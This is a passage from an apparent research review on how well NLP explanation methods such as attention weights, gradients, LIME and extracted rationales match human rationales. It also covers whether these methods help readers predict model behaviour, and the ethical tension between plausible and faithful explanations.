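Random weights would give about 0.5 in the last column, so on GFBF the weights were worse than random before training on rationales and much better afterwards. The model may have come to rely on the marked words, or it may have relied on "hurt" all along and only the weights moved to it. The better labels show that something in the model changed, but the table does not show which of these happened. Telling them apart would require counting how often the most influential word was a marked word before and after the training.

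On MPQA, the labels improved and crowd workers preferred the trained weights to the original ones more often than the reverse (34.7% against 18.0%; the rest were undecided). However, the weights did not identify the most influential word. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the long rationales, which average more than four words and include unnecessary ones, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". That can't be the whole explanation, because if the weights had been concentrated on the rationale and the most influential word was in it, finding that word would have taken about five checks, not seventeen. More likely, the model often relied on words outside the rationale, or the weights missed the rationale in new sentences.

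Kamp and colleagues tested this kind of training much more widely in 2025. They used 14 versions of six datasets and four transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. An extra loss term pushed the attention weights in the last layer towards the marked words. Averaged over three runs, label F1 improved in 6 of the 14 cases for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across runs in five of BERT's six cases but in none of GPT-Neo's. BERT gained most on recognising arguments about topics missing from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

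BERT's higher label F1 on unfamiliar topics is only indirect evidence that it stopped relying on topic words and started using the words that mark an argument, and the other three models did not consistently improve. The extra term acts on the last layer, after the transformer has mixed information from the whole text many times. As in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, the weights can change without a matching change in the words the prediction depends on. A film-review classifier could give "delightful" all the weight in the last layer and still use an actor's name, if earlier layers had copied information about the name to that position. Comparing the effect of removing the marked words before and after the extra training would show whether the model had become more dependent on them.

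Mihaila's small network predicts human rationales from BERT's attention without changing BERT. For each word, it receives 24 numbers from the last layer: the attention weights from the classification token to the word and from the word back to the token, in each of 12 heads. The network is trained on two tasks and tested on a third. It reached a token F1 of 0.398 on sentiment, 0.468 on grammar and 0.473 on hate speech, higher than any of the established methods.

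Part of this lead comes from how the methods select words. The small network can choose a different number of words for each text, while the other methods had to choose a fixed number, such as the 15 words on CoLA. In a comparison of the full rankings, which needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods were slightly better than the small network on grammar and hate speech.

The small network's scores show which words people would probably mark, given BERT's attention pattern. They don't depend on the label BERT assigns, because the 24 numbers come from a step before that decision. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" in BERT's output layer would leave every explanation unchanged. Mihaila prefers agreement with people to deletion tests as a standard, but such agreement is weak evidence here because Mihaila trained the network to produce it.

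## Whether agreement with people makes an explanation convincing or useful

Measuring plausibility by overlap with human marks assumes that readers find closer matches more convincing, but few studies have checked this. *WT5?!* (2020), a study of language models trained to explain their predictions, treats overlap as only a loose measure of quality. It relies instead on five raters per explanation, who judge whether the explanation supports the label.

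### Overlap and readers' ratings

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, directly compared how much explanations overlapped with human annotations and how highly people rated them. Ten people marked the most relevant parts of each image or text in a collection, and each part was weighted by how many of them had marked it. The comparison used no text, only 100 photographs of cats and dogs with heatmaps of the areas that mattered to an image classifier. Another 200 people rated "how good" the heatmaps were on a scale from 1 to 10.

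The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how well a heatmap matched the ten people's marks and at 0.27 with how well it matched a plain outline of the animal. Marks from several people are therefore the better reference, but agreement with them accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings (0.43 squared).

Part of the gap comes from how people judge errors. Raters were harsher on heatmaps that missed part of the animal than on ones that included background. Token F1 treats a missing word and an extra word equally, so if people judge text explanations the same way, it penalises extra words too heavily. Raters were also lenient when a photograph showed several animals and the heatmap covered only one. They may have thought one cat was enough evidence for "cat", much as one clause of praise can be enough evidence that a review is favourable.

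*Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024) reports a similar gap for text. On HotpotQA, a system answers a question and selects the facts in the text that support its answer. The F1 between the selected and annotated facts poorly predicted how well users avoided false positives (presumably, accepting wrong answers). Automatic scores in general were only weakly related to users' ratings.

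### Recovering the label from a few words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, tested whether people could label a text from an explanation, instead of asking for their opinion of the explanation. Crowd workers saw the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words of a text, with a dot for each hidden word, and were asked for its label. The texts were 100 film reviews and 100 news items in four categories, and BERT had classified all of them correctly. Five of the 400 workers judged each selection of words, and the selection counted as a success if the correct label got more votes than any other answer, including "I don't know".

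The table shows success rates in percent. The overall result is an average over the five lengths, weighted slightly toward the harder ones.

| Method | Reviews, 5 words | Reviews, overall | News, 5 words | News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 66.9 | 56 | 72.8 |
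| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 68.1 |
| Gradient×input | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 71.5 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 62.9 |
| Random words | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |

With integrated gradients, workers identified 28 of the 100 reviews correctly from a few words but got them wrong after seeing more. For one negative review, they were right when they saw five words, including "problem", but wrong when they saw twenty.

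Lu and colleagues compare their crowd's ranking with earlier results on film reviews. The crowd put LIME last, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness put it first. Lu and colleagues conclude that a method can do well on automatic measures without being helpful to people. But LIME accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, comprehensiveness puts the same three methods at the top as the crowd does, and random words at the bottom. The automatic results also came from a different study, and Lu and colleagues ran LIME with a software library's default settings. LIME's poor result with the crowd may reflect those settings, such as the number of altered copies, more than a problem with automatic measures.

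They also compare their results with the ERASER figures for overlap with human rationales on film reviews. The ERASER order (attention, then gradients, then LIME) is close to the crowd's ranking. This supports using overlap to predict how much a reader can learn from the selected words, but only three methods appear in both studies, and the studies used different reviews and partly different models.

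Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* and also asked about confidence and readability. They propose FRESH, which first selects part of a text and then classifies the text with a model that sees only that part. Three people judged each selection, for 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions. The "older system" in the table also selects words before classifying, but trains both steps together.

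| Selected text | Reviews: correct | Confidence (1–4) | Readability (1–5) | MultiRC: correct | Confidence (1–4) | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 3.44 | 3.82 | 87% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one passage | 92% | 3.31 | 3.88 | 69% | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.23 | 3.63 | 65% | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Older system, one passage | 88% | 3.39 | 4.17 | 57% | 2.90 | 3.63 |
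| Random passage | 84% | 3.18 | 3.80 | 65% | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random words | 65% | 2.09 | 2.07 | 58% | 2.56 | 2.39 |

Human rationales were the most useful on both datasets, so the words that one person marks help other people reach the label. Readability depends much more on whether the words form a continuous passage. A random passage from a film review was as easy to read as a human rationale, and the older system's passages were easier still, although people learned less from them. On MultiRC, people who saw the older system's passages were right less often than people who saw random ones, but were no less confident. With only 100 questions, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but people's confidence clearly didn't indicate how accurate they were.

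Both studies measure whether readers can find the correct label, which they can do without understanding the model. The problem is clearest where Lu and colleagues repeated their test with another 400 workers on texts that BERT had misclassified. With five words from integrated gradients, workers found the correct topic for 50 of 100 news items, more than with any other method. But if the scores explained BERT's actual prediction, an accurate explanation should have led workers to BERT's wrong topic. Counting how often they chose that topic would have shown whether the words helped them understand the error.

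### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for the text that the explanation belongs to. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one text with the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed text. The usual measure is the gain over predictions made without the explanation:

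$$\Delta = \mathrm{Score}_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathrm{Score}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

For example, the shop's classifier calls every review good if it contains the word "app". A customer writes "Broke after a day. Sent from our app". Someone who has seen "app" highlighted in an earlier review can predict that the classifier will call this one good, but someone who has seen "delightful" and "sturdy" highlighted instead will probably predict the opposite. The second explanation is more plausible but makes the prediction worse, so $\Delta$ can be negative.

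Studies with human participants have had mixed results. In one study that Mohseni and colleagues cite, people learned new information about an image classifier from saliency maps but still largely could not predict its behaviour.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares attributions with explanations that models write themselves, using a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a question, one model's answer and an explanation, and had to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 such pairs of questions.

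The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes. To make them comparable with written explanations, Hong and Roth put the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model turned the same evidence into more fluent text. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

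| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence, template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence with its top words, template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word, template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

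Single words were useless here, although most comparisons with human annotations score them. The rewritten attributions read better than the templates, but the fluency did not help, and they were much less useful than quoting the top sentence alone.

The large gains from step-by-step reasoning are harder to interpret because the reasoning often restates facts from the passage that may also answer the second question. To test this, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of a different model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or the task rather than about Llama. This is a general weakness of simulatability, because when a model is usually right, any explanation that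 helps the predictor find the right answer also helps it predict the model.

Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match people's. The same question is open for the results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

### How readers misread heatmaps

Even an accurate explanation can mislead if people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded in red according to its score. For each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The scores were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the shading from that of the words.

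The shading had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so the workers mostly understood the heatmap. But for words of up to about eight letters, they also rated longer words as more important than shorter ones with the same shading, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They rated words in long sentences lower, and their ratings rose during the experiment.

Workers also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people were partly rating how much each word would matter to them, rather than how much it mattered to the model. One worker saw a shaded full stop after "Room was amazing", couldn't see why it would be important and gave it a 3. If a classifier relies on punctuation, such readers will underestimate this and think the model is more like a human reader than the heatmap indicates.

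Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers on a fact-checking task, and with 60 English speakers and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length mattered in all three studies. Sentiment had an effect only in the first, but the German study didn't test for it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the words next to a shaded word also influence how people judge it.

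Bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours reduced the drift in ratings over time. Both changes are easy to make, but neither stops readers from bringing in their own view of which words matter.

### Highlights taken as reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people attribute human intentions to the process that chose the highlighted words. Readers might take the highlights as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it picked afterwards to support its decision. A summary should contain everything that influenced the decision, but evidence only has to support it, so a reader who mistakes evidence for a summary will wrongly conclude that the unmarked words played no part.

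Systems like FRESH give the classifier only the selected words, but this does not guarantee the first reading, because the selecting model may already have made the prediction. In an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer of a film about Iran is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selecting model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to imitate human rationales. It predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", and the classifier also predicts "negative". The highlight matches what an annotator would mark, so the reader takes the error for an innocent mistake rather than the result of prejudice.

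Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights could carry hidden information. They trained another network to predict a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system it was right on 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in the design prevents the system's classifier from using the positions, but this result does not prove that it did.

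Their solution reverses the order. The model first predicts the label from the full text, and the system then looks for words from which the same model reaches the same label. Readers can correctly take these words as evidence for the prediction. But they may not be the words that mattered most, since a model that had relied on "Iran" might also predict "negative" from "disappointed" alone.

### Plausibility as an aim

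Plausible explanations are useful to people who need help with a decision more than they need insight into a model. A doctor who asks whether a trial found an effect can use a highlighted sentence to check the answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Jain and colleagues mention a similar use, in which people classify long documents from short extracts. Agreement with human rationales is a sensible measure for these uses because the rationales mark the evidence that people need. Mohseni and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations that made no sense to users reduced their trust in a system and their reliance on it, which is a drawback if the system is accurate.

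Jacovi and Goldberg object that people who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. They consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a system designed to convince people is designed to do so even when it is wrong. Experiments that Mohseni and colleagues review support this concern. In one, unfaithful explanations led people to accept wrong predictions. In another, misleading explanations significantly increased trust among experts in law and criminal justice.

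An invented example shows why both sides can point to evidence. A model makes 100 predictions, and 90 are right. Without explanations, its users accept 80 of the right predictions and 6 of the wrong ones, so they judge 84 predictions correctly. With convincing explanations that carry no information about the model, they accept 88 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so they judge 89 correctly. The explanations would look successful in a study that measured only trust or overall accuracy. But users would have judged 90 correctly by accepting everything, and they now catch one error instead of four. That trade may be acceptable for predictions about film reviews, but not for predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend.

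Studies of explanations should report how often users accept the model's predictions, separately for right and wrong predictions. An explanation can help users reject a wrong prediction by pointing to text that contradicts it, and overlap with the text people marked may measure this reasonably well. But an explanation can also help users by exposing a shortcut, such as the model's reliance on an actor's name, and this kind of explanation gets a lower overlap score.
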